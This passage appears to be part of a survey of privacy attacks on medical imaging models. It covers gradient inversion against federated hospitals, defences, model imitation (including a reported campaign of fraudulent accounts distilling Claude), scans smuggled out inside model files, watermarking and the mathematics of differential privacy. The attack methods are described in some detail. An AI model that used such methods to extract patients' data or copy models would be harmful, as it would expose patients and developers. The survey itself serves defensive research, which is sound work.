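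leakage = (SSIM with the real scan − SSIM with the average image) / SSIM with the average image

If a reconstruction scores 0.53 against a patient's X-ray and 0.60 against the average image, the leakage is about −0.12, and the reconstruction looks more like the average than like the patient's X-ray. Jiang and colleagues treat any value below zero as negligible. This goes too far, because a mostly generic image could still show a revealing feature, such as the swallowed ring in Dombrowski and Kainz's example.

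A more direct test would be to run the reconstruction through patient-matching software, such as Packhäuser and colleagues' chest X-ray network, and check whether it identifies the right person. Raggio and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues instead report image similarity, which does not show whether the chance of identification is high or low.

Computing these scores also requires the original scan, which a real attacker does not have. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDE*, note that a reconstruction made by adjusting a trial image is not guaranteed to match the hospital's data. An attack that uses a generative model may produce a sharp, realistic X-ray of a person who does not exist, and the attacker may have no way to tell.

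### Larger batches, certified copies and vision transformers

Recent attacks have removed some of these limits, usually by adding a different requirement. Carletti and colleagues assumed an honest-but-curious coordinator and attacked updates computed from 256 images of 224 by 224 pixels. They produced noisy reconstructions with an existing attack, then cleaned them with a diffusion model trained on that attack's typical mistakes. The cleaning improved similarity by up to 46% on a score designed to match human perception. The attacker needs a set of images resembling the hospital's, which is easy to get for chest X-rays because several large collections are public.

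*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a dishonest coordinator that changes the network's weights but not its design. In most imaging networks, the layers that allow the division trick come late, so dividing the gradients gives processed features rather than the scan. ARES sets the weights of the earlier layers so that these features keep enough information to rebuild the scan. It then looks for an image that would produce the features and is built from as few wave patterns as possible, which works because real images compress well. Two of the test sets were medical, and the table compares ARES with FedLeak, a 2025 attack that leaves the model unaltered.

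| Batch size | Skin lesions, FedLeak (PSNR) | Skin lesions, ARES (PSNR) | Lung and colon tissue, FedLeak (PSNR) | Lung and colon tissue, ARES (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.3 | 120.9 | 17.7 | 106.6 |
| 64 | 22.2 | 70.0 | 16.1 | 67.4 |
| 256 | No meaningful image | 37.7 | No meaningful image | 33.1 |

Even at a batch size of 256, the typical pixel error for skin lesions was about 1.3% of the brightness range. But the networks were small, with four layers, and Gong and colleagues show that without special settings the attack's error bound gets worse as layers are added.

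Diana and colleagues designed an attack that lets a malicious coordinator check whether a reconstructed record is real. The coordinator sorts records into slices with thresholds, as in the two-neuron example, then looks at each slice again after randomly changing the last layer's weights. A record that is alone in its slice comes back as the same list of numbers multiplied by a different factor. If two records share the slice, the proportions of the blend change, so the coordinator divides the slice further. In a test on income records, the attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, and the coordinator could verify them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, but it also produced about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify.

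This method needs a fully connected first layer, which is common in models for tabular data but not in models for scans. In the main test, each client also took one training step on its whole dataset, whereas hospitals usually take many small steps.

Jiang and colleagues' attacks failed on a vision transformer, a type of model that divides an image into patches, and they concluded that it needed no defence. Fine-tuning with a common method called LoRA should make an attack even harder, because the hospital trains and shares only a small set of added weights. However, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that the missing information was the position of each patch. They had the coordinator specify extra trainable weights that record position, and used a generative model to search for images.

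For small everyday photographs, this raised the average SSIM from 0.34 to 0.79 with one image per batch, and from 0.13 to 0.63 with four images per batch. The gain was small with 16 or 32. Badiya and colleagues call this coordinator honest because it declares the extra weights. It still has to persuade the hospitals to accept a design that helps the attack.

### Are the conditions realistic?

People who consider the threat small argue first that hospitals train for many steps before sending an update. If hospital C divides its 1,000 X-rays into batches of eight, it takes 125 steps before it sends anything. In Badiya and colleagues' tests, only two to eight steps on 16 images reduced the SSIM of the rebuilt images to between 0.22 and 0.24. The argument is good when the hospital is large and the coordinator is honest. It is weaker for a clinic that joins with a handful of rare cases, because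 its update may depend on very few scans.

The argument about honesty is less convincing because, as Gong and colleagues point out, an intruder who briefly controls the server could send the doctored weights. Deliberate cheating by the coordinator itself seems unlikely, since it is often a hospital or university with a contract and a reputation to protect. Hospitals could inspect the weights they receive for suspicious patterns, such as many neurons with identical weights, though Diana and colleagues describe ways to make parts of a doctored model look more natural. Hospitals cannot detect an attack by an honest-but-curious coordinator, because it changes nothing.

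Hospitals can also remove some of the clues by keeping their normalisation statistics private or choosing a network that has none. This blocks attacks that rely on those statistics, but others may still work. Badiya and colleagues, for example, used a different clue to rebuild images from a vision transformer's updates. Their result overturned the conclusion that transformers need no defence, but not Jiang and colleagues' earlier result, because their images were at most 128 pixels wide, compared with 224 in the earlier test.

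The last disagreement is about what a failed attack proves. It proves only that one attack failed. In the MRI study, for example, a simple membership test succeeded on the same federation where the attack failed. But if failures never counted, no experiment could reassure anyone. A sensible compromise is to count a failure as evidence when the attack was a strong recent one and the federation used its normal settings. By that standard, the evidence suggests that an honest coordinator is unlikely to recover a recognisable scan from a large hospital's update after many training steps. It doesn't offer the same reassurance about a dishonest coordinator or a hacked server.

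### Defences made for this attack

Several research groups have designed defences specifically against gradient inversion, hoping to lose less accuracy than with differential privacy. In Jiang and colleagues' defence, each hospital first attacks itself, using a generative model (the "shadow model") to try to rebuild its own scans. This shows which parts of the scans are easiest to recover. The hospital adds the most noise to those parts of the training images and less to areas that matter for the diagnosis, then computes its real update from the noisy images. The following results are for chest X-rays under Hatamizadeh and colleagues' attack. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so higher scores are better for the patient.

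| Defence | Diagnostic F1 score | SSIM, whole image | SSIM, key region | LPIPS, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.531 | 0.798 | 0.448 |
| Dropping small gradient entries | 0.968 | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.445 |
| Differential privacy | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.799 | 0.710 |
| Shadow model | 0.967 | 0.384 | 0.589 | 0.710 |

The shadow model gave the best protection for a small loss of accuracy. Differential privacy gave no protection as measured by SSIM but did as well as the shadow model on LPIPS, so comparing defences on only one of these similarity measures could lead to the wrong conclusion.

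In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), each hospital keeps its network's final layer and a private list of numbers, and sends only the weights of a second network that generates most of the first network's weights. In tests on single everyday images, this reduced the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.64 to 0.28.

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026), the hospital adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 0), the hospital might send (1, 5). The first number, which reduces the error, is unchanged, but the update points in a very different direction. The tests included chest X-rays.

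Ren and Zhang acknowledge that many existing defences struggle against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Their own general safety bound assumes that the attacker treats the altered gradient as the real one. An attacker who knew how the hospital added the noise could instead search for images that fit the noisy gradient, or average several updates to cancel some of the noise.

Jiang and colleagues tried four attacks that predate the shadow model and were not designed to undo its noise. Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who knows their design, and argue that the private parts would make the attacker's search practically impossible. However, their experiment used a standard attack from 2020, and their analysis assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol. A dishonest coordinator could choose the shared weights to help its attack, as in ARES. Hospitals therefore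 have reason to treat these defences as additions to differential privacy, whose guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows.

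## Experiments that copy a model or carry data out inside one

A trained imaging model can be worth stealing even if it reveals nothing about patients, because building one requires scarce scans that specialists spend many hours labeling. A dishonest researcher can also smuggle out scans by hiding them inside a model, which harms the patients rather than the model's developers.

| Act | What the thief gets | Main victim | Other possible victims |
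|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weight file | The exact model | The developer | Patients whose details the model memorised |
| Imitation | A substitute trained on the model's answers | The developer | Patients diagnosed with a worse copy |
| Smuggling | Scans hidden in a model that a hospital agreed to release | The patients | The hospital, which may lose its reputation or face a ransom demand |

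### What a stolen weight file adds

Anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has a model that works as well as the original, and the developer can't take the copy back. The main defences are access control, encrypted storage and giving the file to as few people as possible. A developer can also keep the file on its own servers and sell only the model's outputs, or use encrypted computation so that a hospital can run the model without seeing its weights.

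These measures protect patients too. A company that offers the sarcoidosis model as an online service could require users to log in, record their queries, and return only "will worsen" or "will not worsen". Someone who steals the weights avoids these controls and can see the exact probability.

Access to a model's weights may add little to membership inference once an attacker knows the model's error on the target scan. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that, under idealised assumptions, the best membership test needs only that error. The weights may help more with reconstruction, since the paper also cites a case in which researchers rebuilt a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights.

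Knolle and colleagues agree that attackers who have the model's weights are a larger threat, but excluded them from their study because they considered such attackers unrealistic when developers deploy a model carefully. This assumption is reasonable for an online service, but not for a federation that gives every hospital the weights.

### Imitating a model from its answers

An attacker who never sees the weights can still train a substitute.

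1. The attacker collects images, which need no labels.
2. It sends them to the model and records the answers.
3. It trains its own network to give the same answers.

The original model labels the images used to train the copy, so specialists don't have to. Developers use the same method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) compares 44 papers on imitating image models and sorts the images attackers use into the original training data, other images of the same kind, unrelated images and artificial ones. Attackers usually can't get hospitals' training data, but public collections contain many similar scans.

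Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, imitated a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. Its developers had trained it on images from a collection of 1,255 images from 218 patients. Raj and colleagues instead used 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos. They sent 5,000 of these to the model, which returned only its top diagnosis for each. They trained a first copy on these answers, used it to help label the remaining frames, and then trained a second copy on all the frames.

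| | Accuracy | Cancers detected | Non-cancers correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.2% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Copy trained only on the 5,000 answers | 71.3% | 78.6% | 81.3% |
| Best copy, using the other frames too | 77.1% | 90% | 76% |
| Radiologist A | 70.0% | 70.7% | 87.3% |
| Radiologist B | 68.3% | 73.2% | 81.1% |

Raj and colleagues stress that the best copy was more accurate than the radiologists. It also raised false alarms on 24% of the images without cancer, compared with 13% and 19% for the radiologists and 10% for the original. The models' test set had only 42 cancer images, so each one changes the detection rate by more than two percentage points. The copy would be a poor replacement for the original, but it would give a competitor an easy starting point.

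A model that writes reports is harder to copy than a classifier because it can produce far more possible answers. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied CheXagent, which writes reports on chest X-rays, without using any medical images. They started with 500 everyday photographs and made a total of 1,500 queries. Unaltered photographs mostly produced repetitive reports with few signs of disease, so they altered the photographs to get more varied reports.

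Shen and colleagues scored each model by how well the clinical findings in its reports matched those in radiologists' reports. On two X-ray collections, CheXagent scored 20.7 and 26.1 out of 100. A copy built on a general-purpose model scored 15.6 and 19.4, about three-quarters as much. Before the attack, the same general-purpose model had scored below 1. Another copy reached 90% and 99% of CheXagent's scores, but they had built it from CheXagent itself, with the language component reset to a general-purpose version. An outsider would not normally be able to start from CheXagent, so three-quarters is a better estimate of how closely an outsider's copy would match it.

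A copy that usually agrees with the original model may still treat some patients differently. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, ran tests that included medical imaging and assessed fairness between groups. They found that copies that matched the original about equally well varied considerably on other measures, so a clinic using an illicit copy could not rely on the safety tests done on the original.

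Imitating a model may also expose the patients in its training data. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes imitation as a step towards attacks on that data. This is plausible, but Raj and colleagues and Shen and colleagues measured how well their copies performed and did not measure what the copies revealed about patients. A copy trained on the original model's answers about other people's scans may have learned very little of what the original memorised about a patient such as Mrs Keller.

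### Query limits and coarser answers

Limiting queries per account offers weak protection when a few thousand queries are enough to make a useful copy of a model. The best-documented real case comes from outside medicine. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. At that rate, eight accounts could have sent all of Raj and colleagues' queries.

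The operator can also look for suspicious patterns across many queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query may look harmless, so the evidence builds up only over time. Anthropic detected the campaigns against it partly through repetitive requests on narrow subjects and payment methods shared between accounts. Such patterns may be harder to spot in imaging, because a busy radiology department also sends thousands of similar scans. But a service that accepts only chest X-rays could probably reject Shen and colleagues' altered photographs with a simple check.

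Query limits do even less for patients. Knolle and colleagues note that their membership test needs only one query about the target record.

Returning a label without a probability only partly protects the developer and the patients. Raj and colleagues made their copies from labels alone, and Brännvall and colleagues cite membership attacks that also work with labels alone, though they need more queries. By contrast, *Exploiting explanations for model extraction via knowledge distillation* found that counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different answer, greatly reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model. Adding differential privacy to the explanations made copying harder.

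Some defences distort the model's answers to make copies of it less accurate. Raj and colleagues tried three, and none did this consistently. When a copy did get worse, the original service usually did too. This is a serious objection in a hospital, because a doctor could receive a wrong answer meant for someone copying the model. Shen and colleagues did not test any defences, but they raise the same objection for written reports, which have to be accurate.

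### Scans hidden in a model that leaves a protected site

Some health organisations let outside researchers work on patients' scans only inside a secure computing environment. They cannot take scans out, but they can ask to export a model they have trained there. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) tested whether a dishonest researcher, or someone with a stolen login, could smuggle scans out in such a model.

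Unlike in accidental memorisation, the attacker puts the scans in the model on purpose, by compressing them and hiding the compressed data in the model's file. The attacker then rebuilds the images outside the site. The model still does its intended job, so the site seems to have a good reason to release it.

Li and colleagues used abdominal CT scans and brain MRI, with models that outlined the liver or a brain tumour. A typical CT scan in the study takes up about 52 megabytes uncompressed, so a 300-megabyte file could hold only five. The attack fitted about 100 scans into a model of roughly that size. It compressed the CT data to a size about 67 times smaller than ordinary lossless compression would.

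The rebuilt scans were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with a typical pixel error of around 1% of the brightness range (a PSNR of about 40 decibels for CT and 38 for MRI). They were also good enough to train new outlining software. The file's size would not necessarily reveal the attack, since common imaging networks can exceed 500 megabytes.

The first countermeasure added random noise to the weights before release, which made the compressed scans unreadable. Li and colleagues then had the attacker switch to a bulkier format that could survive the noise. A model of about 626 megabytes could still carry 4 CT or 42 MRI scans, and destroying those would have taken enough noise to seriously damage the model's performance on its official task. Noise therefore reduces the amount of data that can be stolen by a factor of 30 to 40 but does not prevent theft.

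Li and colleagues call this noise differential privacy, but they based its level on how much the model could tolerate, not on a privacy budget. Training with differential privacy would not solve the problem either if the researcher could edit the file afterwards.

In the other countermeasure, the site trains the model a little further before releasing it. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, developed a version that changes the network's early layers most, because the hidden images depend heavily on them. They tested it against the compression attack and the transpose attack, in which a classifier learns to reproduce training images when run backwards. The table shows the results for the transpose attack.

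| Dataset | Image similarity (SSIM), no defence | SSIM, ordinary further training | SSIM, new method | Diagnostic AUC, before and after new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, 28 pixels wide | 0.956 | 0.732 | 0.115 | 0.881 → 0.878 |
| Chest X-rays, 224 pixels wide | 0.854 | 0.611 | 0.207 | 0.679 → 0.743 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, 512 pixels wide | 0.712 | 0.542 | 0.133 | 0.497 → 0.662 |

The defence improved the X-ray models' AUC, probably because the hidden task had interfered with learning the diagnosis. The MIMIC-CXR model had previously been no better than guessing, so an alert site would have had little reason to release it.

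All the forms of further training that Thellier and colleagues tried stopped the compression attack, but their own method left the MIMIC-CXR model with poor accuracy. The test was also easy, because the hidden data in their version of the attack lost precision even without a defence. They describe a sturdier way to hide data that held up better in preliminary tests. Further training is a sensible routine step, but it doesn't prove that a model contains no hidden data.

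Many research environments lack basic checks on models. Brännvall and colleagues cite interviews with twenty such environments that found no guidelines or mature tools for assessing models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites a UK study with similar findings. Some tools are now available, including SACRO-ML, a software package that warns about risky settings before training and runs membership tests afterwards. Findata, the Finnish health data authority, asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model.

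These checks protect patients mainly against accidental memorisation. A membership test examines the model's answers, and scans can be hidden in the model file without changing those answers much. To catch smuggling, Li and colleagues recommend that sites also vet their users, inspect the code and any model brought in from outside, and control the last stage of training. Instead of exporting the model, a site can keep it inside and answer queries, a service it can later restrict or withdraw.

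### Ownership when every hospital has a copy

Each member of a federation already has the model's weights, so it can steal the model without breaking in. The hospitals' copies are identical, so if one is found for sale, nothing in it shows which hospital it came from.

A watermark can help owners trace a copied model. In *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator trains each participant's copy to give a particular answer to unusual images, such as handwritten digits. If the owners suspect that an online service is using their model, they can send it these images and see whose copy it matches. The coordinator reserves 1% of the weights for the watermark and leaves them out of the averaging so that the participants' watermarks do not mix.

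In simulations with ten participants and non-medical images, the method traced 99.58% of copies on average and lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points. The marks largely survived further training and the removal of 30% to 70% of the weights. Removing more of the weights weakened the marks but also ruined the model. The tests did not cover substitute models trained on the original model's outputs. *FedOT* (2026) applies a similar idea to federated image generators. One part of its mark proves ownership, and the other identifies the participant that leaked the model.

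Xu and colleagues' method may be harder to use for a model like the sarcoidosis one. They acknowledge that it may not scale well when a model has few possible answers, and the sarcoidosis model has only two. The coordinator also needs each hospital's own values for the reserved weights, which conflicts with secure aggregation.

Xu and colleagues assume that the coordinator is honest. In *FLClear*, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025) consider a coordinator that could erase the hospitals' contributions or claim sole ownership of the model. Their method gives each participant its own watermark, which the participant can recover from the model as a picture. A watermark can support a claim of ownership, but the hospitals still have to agree on who owns what, preferably before training starts.

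Watermarks do not directly protect patients, because whoever has a stolen model can attack it long before the owners recognise it. Watermarks may still encourage hospitals to guard their copies more carefully. If a stolen model carries hospital C's mark, the owners know which copy leaked, but not whether an employee sold it or an intruder took it.

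## What differential privacy proves

Differential privacy limits what any attack on a model, even one not yet invented, can reveal about one record, as long as the training software meets certain conditions. But the limit can be too loose to protect patients, and it may apply to a single image when the hospital meant it to cover all of a patient's data.

### Two datasets that differ in one record

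Take a training set of 10,000 X-rays and call it D. Remove Mrs Keller's X-ray and call the rest D′. Private training adds random noise, so running it twice on the same data produces two different models. Differential privacy compares how likely a given result is with D and with D′. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) applied to neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

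Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every pair of datasets that differ in one record, whichever of the two comes first.

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a kind of result that occurs in 1% of training runs without Mrs Keller's X-ray can occur in at most about 2.7% of runs with it.

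If the allowance δ is slightly above 1/n, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record out of n and still meet the definition, as Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the draft of NIST's guidance. For 10,000 X-rays, δ therefore has to be well below 1 in 10,000. Near and Darais consider 10⁻⁵ reasonable in most cases.

The Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in private training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. One noise level corresponds to many pairs of ε and δ, so an ε quoted without its δ means little. In an example from Near and Darais, ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² describes the same guarantee as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. NIST issued the final guidance in March 2025, with changes intended to make the wording more precise.

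### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an insurer runs some test on the finished model to decide whether Mrs Keller's X-ray was in the training data. Let S be all the models for which the test gives a positive result. The probability of S with her X-ray in the data is the test's true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability without it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives the bound in *That which we call private* (2019):

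TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This derivation doesn't depend on how the test works, so the bound holds even if the insurer has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every other patient's scan. The table shows the bound at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, leaving out δ. The last column assumes the insurer already thought there was a 1% chance that Mrs Keller was in the training set. A positive result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

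| ε | e^ε | Most members any test can find | Highest probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. The definition also limits negative results, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the two sets of limits together are equivalent to differential privacy. Using both lowers the limit at ε = 8 only to 99.97%.

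The actual protection at ε = 8 may be better than this, because ε and δ summarize the trade-off between false positives and detections in only two numbers. If every training step uses all the scans, the exact trade-off is easy to calculate from the noise level. With ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a test can then find at most about 8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Developers should therefore publish the noise level, batch size and number of steps as well as ε, so that others can calculate the tighter limit.

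### One step of private training

Abadi and colleagues' method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each scan's influence at every training step. They rejected the alternative of training a model normally and adding noise to the finished weights because nobody can say precisely how much those weights depend on one scan. The noise would therefore have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model.

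1. The software picks scans for the batch at random, giving each scan the same chance.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each scan.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry in the sum. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
6. It divides by the planned batch size, L, and updates the weights as in ordinary training.

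In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of scan i:

w ← w − (η/L) · (Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise)

Take a model with two weights, both at 0.50, and a batch of four scans, with C = 1, σ = 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1.

| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Patient 2 | (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | (0, −0.8) |
| Patient 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
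| Mrs Keller | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (3.9, 3.6) | | (1.5, 0.4) |

Suppose the noise is (−0.7, 0.8). The noisy sum is (0.8, 1.2), dividing by four gives (0.2, 0.3), and the weights become 0.48 and 0.47.

Without clipping, Mrs Keller's unusual X-ray would have dominated this step. After clipping, it can shift the sum by a distance of at most 1, and the noise typically shifts each entry by about as much. Anyone who sees the result will struggle to tell whether her X-ray contributed. But the noise has also obscured the useful signal. The average without noise would have been (0.375, 0.1). In a batch of 4,000, the software would divide the same noise by 4,000 instead of 4, so private training works better with large batches.

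### How the budget adds up and why small datasets need more noise

Each training step reveals a little more about the data. The simplest way to track this is to add up the privacy budgets, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. Training takes thousands of steps, so the sum would soon be too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

Developers use a "privacy accountant", a calculation that gives a much lower total for the same training. It takes into account that each batch leaves out most scans and that the privacy losses from separate steps partly offset one another. Roughly,

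ε ∝ q√T / σ

where q is the chance that a given scan is in the batch and T is the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. Their accountant put the total at ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier general theorem. The training and its noise were identical, and only the proof had improved.

That example could describe training on 10,000 scans in batches of 100, with 100 passes through the data. If hospital C trained alone on its 1,000 scans with the same batch size and number of passes, q would rise to 10% and T would fall to 1,000. This would raise q√T from 1 to about 3.2, so the hospital would need a σ of nearly 13 for the same budget. It could keep σ at 4 by cutting the batch size to 10, but it would then divide the noise by 10 instead of 100, leaving more noise in each update. A larger pool of scans needs less noise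 for the same budget, which is a privacy argument for federated learning.

*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) adds that small datasets often need more passes, which raises the noise further. Developers also can't simply train until the model stops improving, because the planned number of passes determines how much noise each step needs.

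### Why reconstruction can be hard when membership is easy

Membership inference has two possible answers, so an attacker with no information is right half the time. Rebuilding an unknown X-ray is much harder to do by luck. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proved that when δ = 0,

probability of successful reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε

where κ is the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the model. The table assumes that the attacker has a list of equally likely candidates, one of which is the real scan.

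| Candidates | κ | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27% | None | None |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 30% | None |
| 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.0000003% | 0.0003% | 49% |

A budget of ε = 8 gives almost complete protection against an attacker choosing among a billion candidates, but no protection against one choosing among ten. If the attacker knows almost nothing about an image with thousands of pixels, reconstruction can be practically impossible even at a very large ε.

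The bound depends on κ, which is a judgement about the attacker, not a property of the model. Its value also depends on what counts as success. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car from which an attacker may want only the four digits on the number plate. That leaves 10,000 possibilities, however many pixels the photograph has. Similarly, an attacker who wants to know only whether Mrs Keller's sarcoidosis got worse has two possibilities to choose from, so a low bound on the chance of reconstructing her whole X-ray does not mean that fact is protected.

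Hayes and colleagues also calculated tighter bounds directly from the training settings. Their attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, knows all the training data except the target, and has ten candidates for it. At ε = 4, the simple formula doesn't limit the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate, but the direct bound was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and 35% when it used 99%. Blind guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Their best attack reached about 15% and 32%, so the bounds were close to the real risk. Two models with the same ε can therefore have quite different reconstruction risks.

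Ziller and colleagues applied this kind of bound to medical images. Their worst-case attacker has access to the dataset and only has to match the gradients to an image in it. At ε = 8, the limit on this attacker's success was 0.04% for the large radiology collection RadImageNet, 1.2% for about 10,000 skin images, and 18% for a small set of liver scans. If the attacker did not have the target image, the limits fell to 0.01%, 0.04% and 3.7%, even assuming that every successful reconstruction is perfect.

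They argue that patients care much more about reconstruction than membership inference, so hospitals can often accept privacy budgets too large to prevent membership inference. This is reasonable for a general emergency department model, but not for the sarcoidosis model.

### One image, one patient or one hospital

The definition protects one "record", and the developer decides what a record is. Near and Darais consider this choice, called the unit of privacy, more important than ε in many ways. Most research on images protects one image at a time. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes this as appropriate only if each person contributes no more than one image.

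If a patient contributes k images, an image-level guarantee of (ε, δ) still implies a guarantee for the patient, but a weaker one:

(kε, k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ)

Suppose the image-level guarantee is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Mrs Keller has had ten chest X-rays.

| Images from one patient | Patient's ε | Patient's δ | Most members a test can find at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.27% |
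| 2 | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.81 | No limit |

This formula is conservative, so ten images may leak less than it allows. But the developer still can't promise Mrs Keller anything useful, which is why some patients in Knolle and colleagues' 2026 audit scored above the image-level limit. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the model had ε = 1.99 per image and one patient had 124 images in the whole collection. The formula put that patient's δ above 1, which guarantees nothing.

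The software can protect patients directly by picking patients instead of images at random, combining each patient's gradients into one, and clipping the result. It can also keep only a few images per patient and add more noise to cover them. With either method, 10,000 X-rays from 1,000 patients count as only 1,000 units, so the training set needs more noise, as any small dataset does. The developer also has to know which images belong to the same patient, which Ziller and colleagues did not know for RadImageNet.

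A hospital-level guarantee would hide whether a hospital took part. The same kind of guarantee can work for phones, where thousands of users may join a round, but not for three hospitals. If each hospital's update has a maximum length of 1 and σ is 4, averaging three updates leaves noise of about 1.3 in every weight, which is more than the maximum length of the average update. With 1,000 participants, the noise in each weight would be 0.004.

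### Noise from each hospital or from the coordinator

In a federation, either the coordinator adds noise after combining the hospitals' updates, or each hospital adds noise to its own update before sending it (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025, *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*). Noise added by the coordinator protects patients only from people who use the finished model, not from the coordinator.

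If each hospital clips its own gradients and adds enough noise, the guarantee also holds against the coordinator, even one that sends doctored weights, because clipping caps each scan's influence whatever the weights are. But the extra noise makes the model less accurate. When three hospitals each add the full amount of noise, the total noise has √3 (about 1.7) times the standard deviation that a trusted coordinator would need.

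Secure aggregation can avoid this extra noise. If the coordinator sees only the sum, each hospital can add 1/√3 of the full noise, and the three portions combine to the full amount. The guarantee then depends on the hospitals behaving honestly. If A and B share their updates and noise with the coordinator, hospital C's patients are protected only by C's own noise, which is 58% of the intended level.

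Near and Darais use "local" for a stricter arrangement, in which each person adds noise before handing over any data. They say it is rarely used for machine learning because it adds so much noise. In a hospital federation, the hospital normally adds the "local" noise, so patients still have to trust it with their original scans.

### What the theorem leaves out

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn because a particular patient took part. It doesn't hide facts about whole groups. If the model learns that a pattern of scarring usually means sarcoidosis will worsen, an insurer with a patient's X-ray can use this to predict the course of her disease. The insurer could do so even if her hospital had never joined the project, so the prediction doesn't break the guarantee.

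The theorem also does not cover the original files. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data makes the guarantee meaningless, and that adding noise to one release does not protect another release made from the same data without noise.

The software also has to do what the proof assumes. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can make small amounts of noise disappear, and the time a query takes can reveal information if outsiders can measure it. Near and Darais therefore recommend well-tested software libraries over custom code. The training method can also violate the proof's assumptions. In one comparison model in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, each image's loss depended on the other images in the batch, so clipping did not limit one image's influence as the proof requires. The accountant still calculated ε = 1.99, but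 the paper correctly treats that model as having no guarantee.

The theorem does not determine which budget is acceptable. According to Near and Darais, the current consensus is that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, for which the protection is less clear. Ziller and colleagues call their choice of budgets arbitrary, although they included 1 and 8 because other researchers commonly use them.

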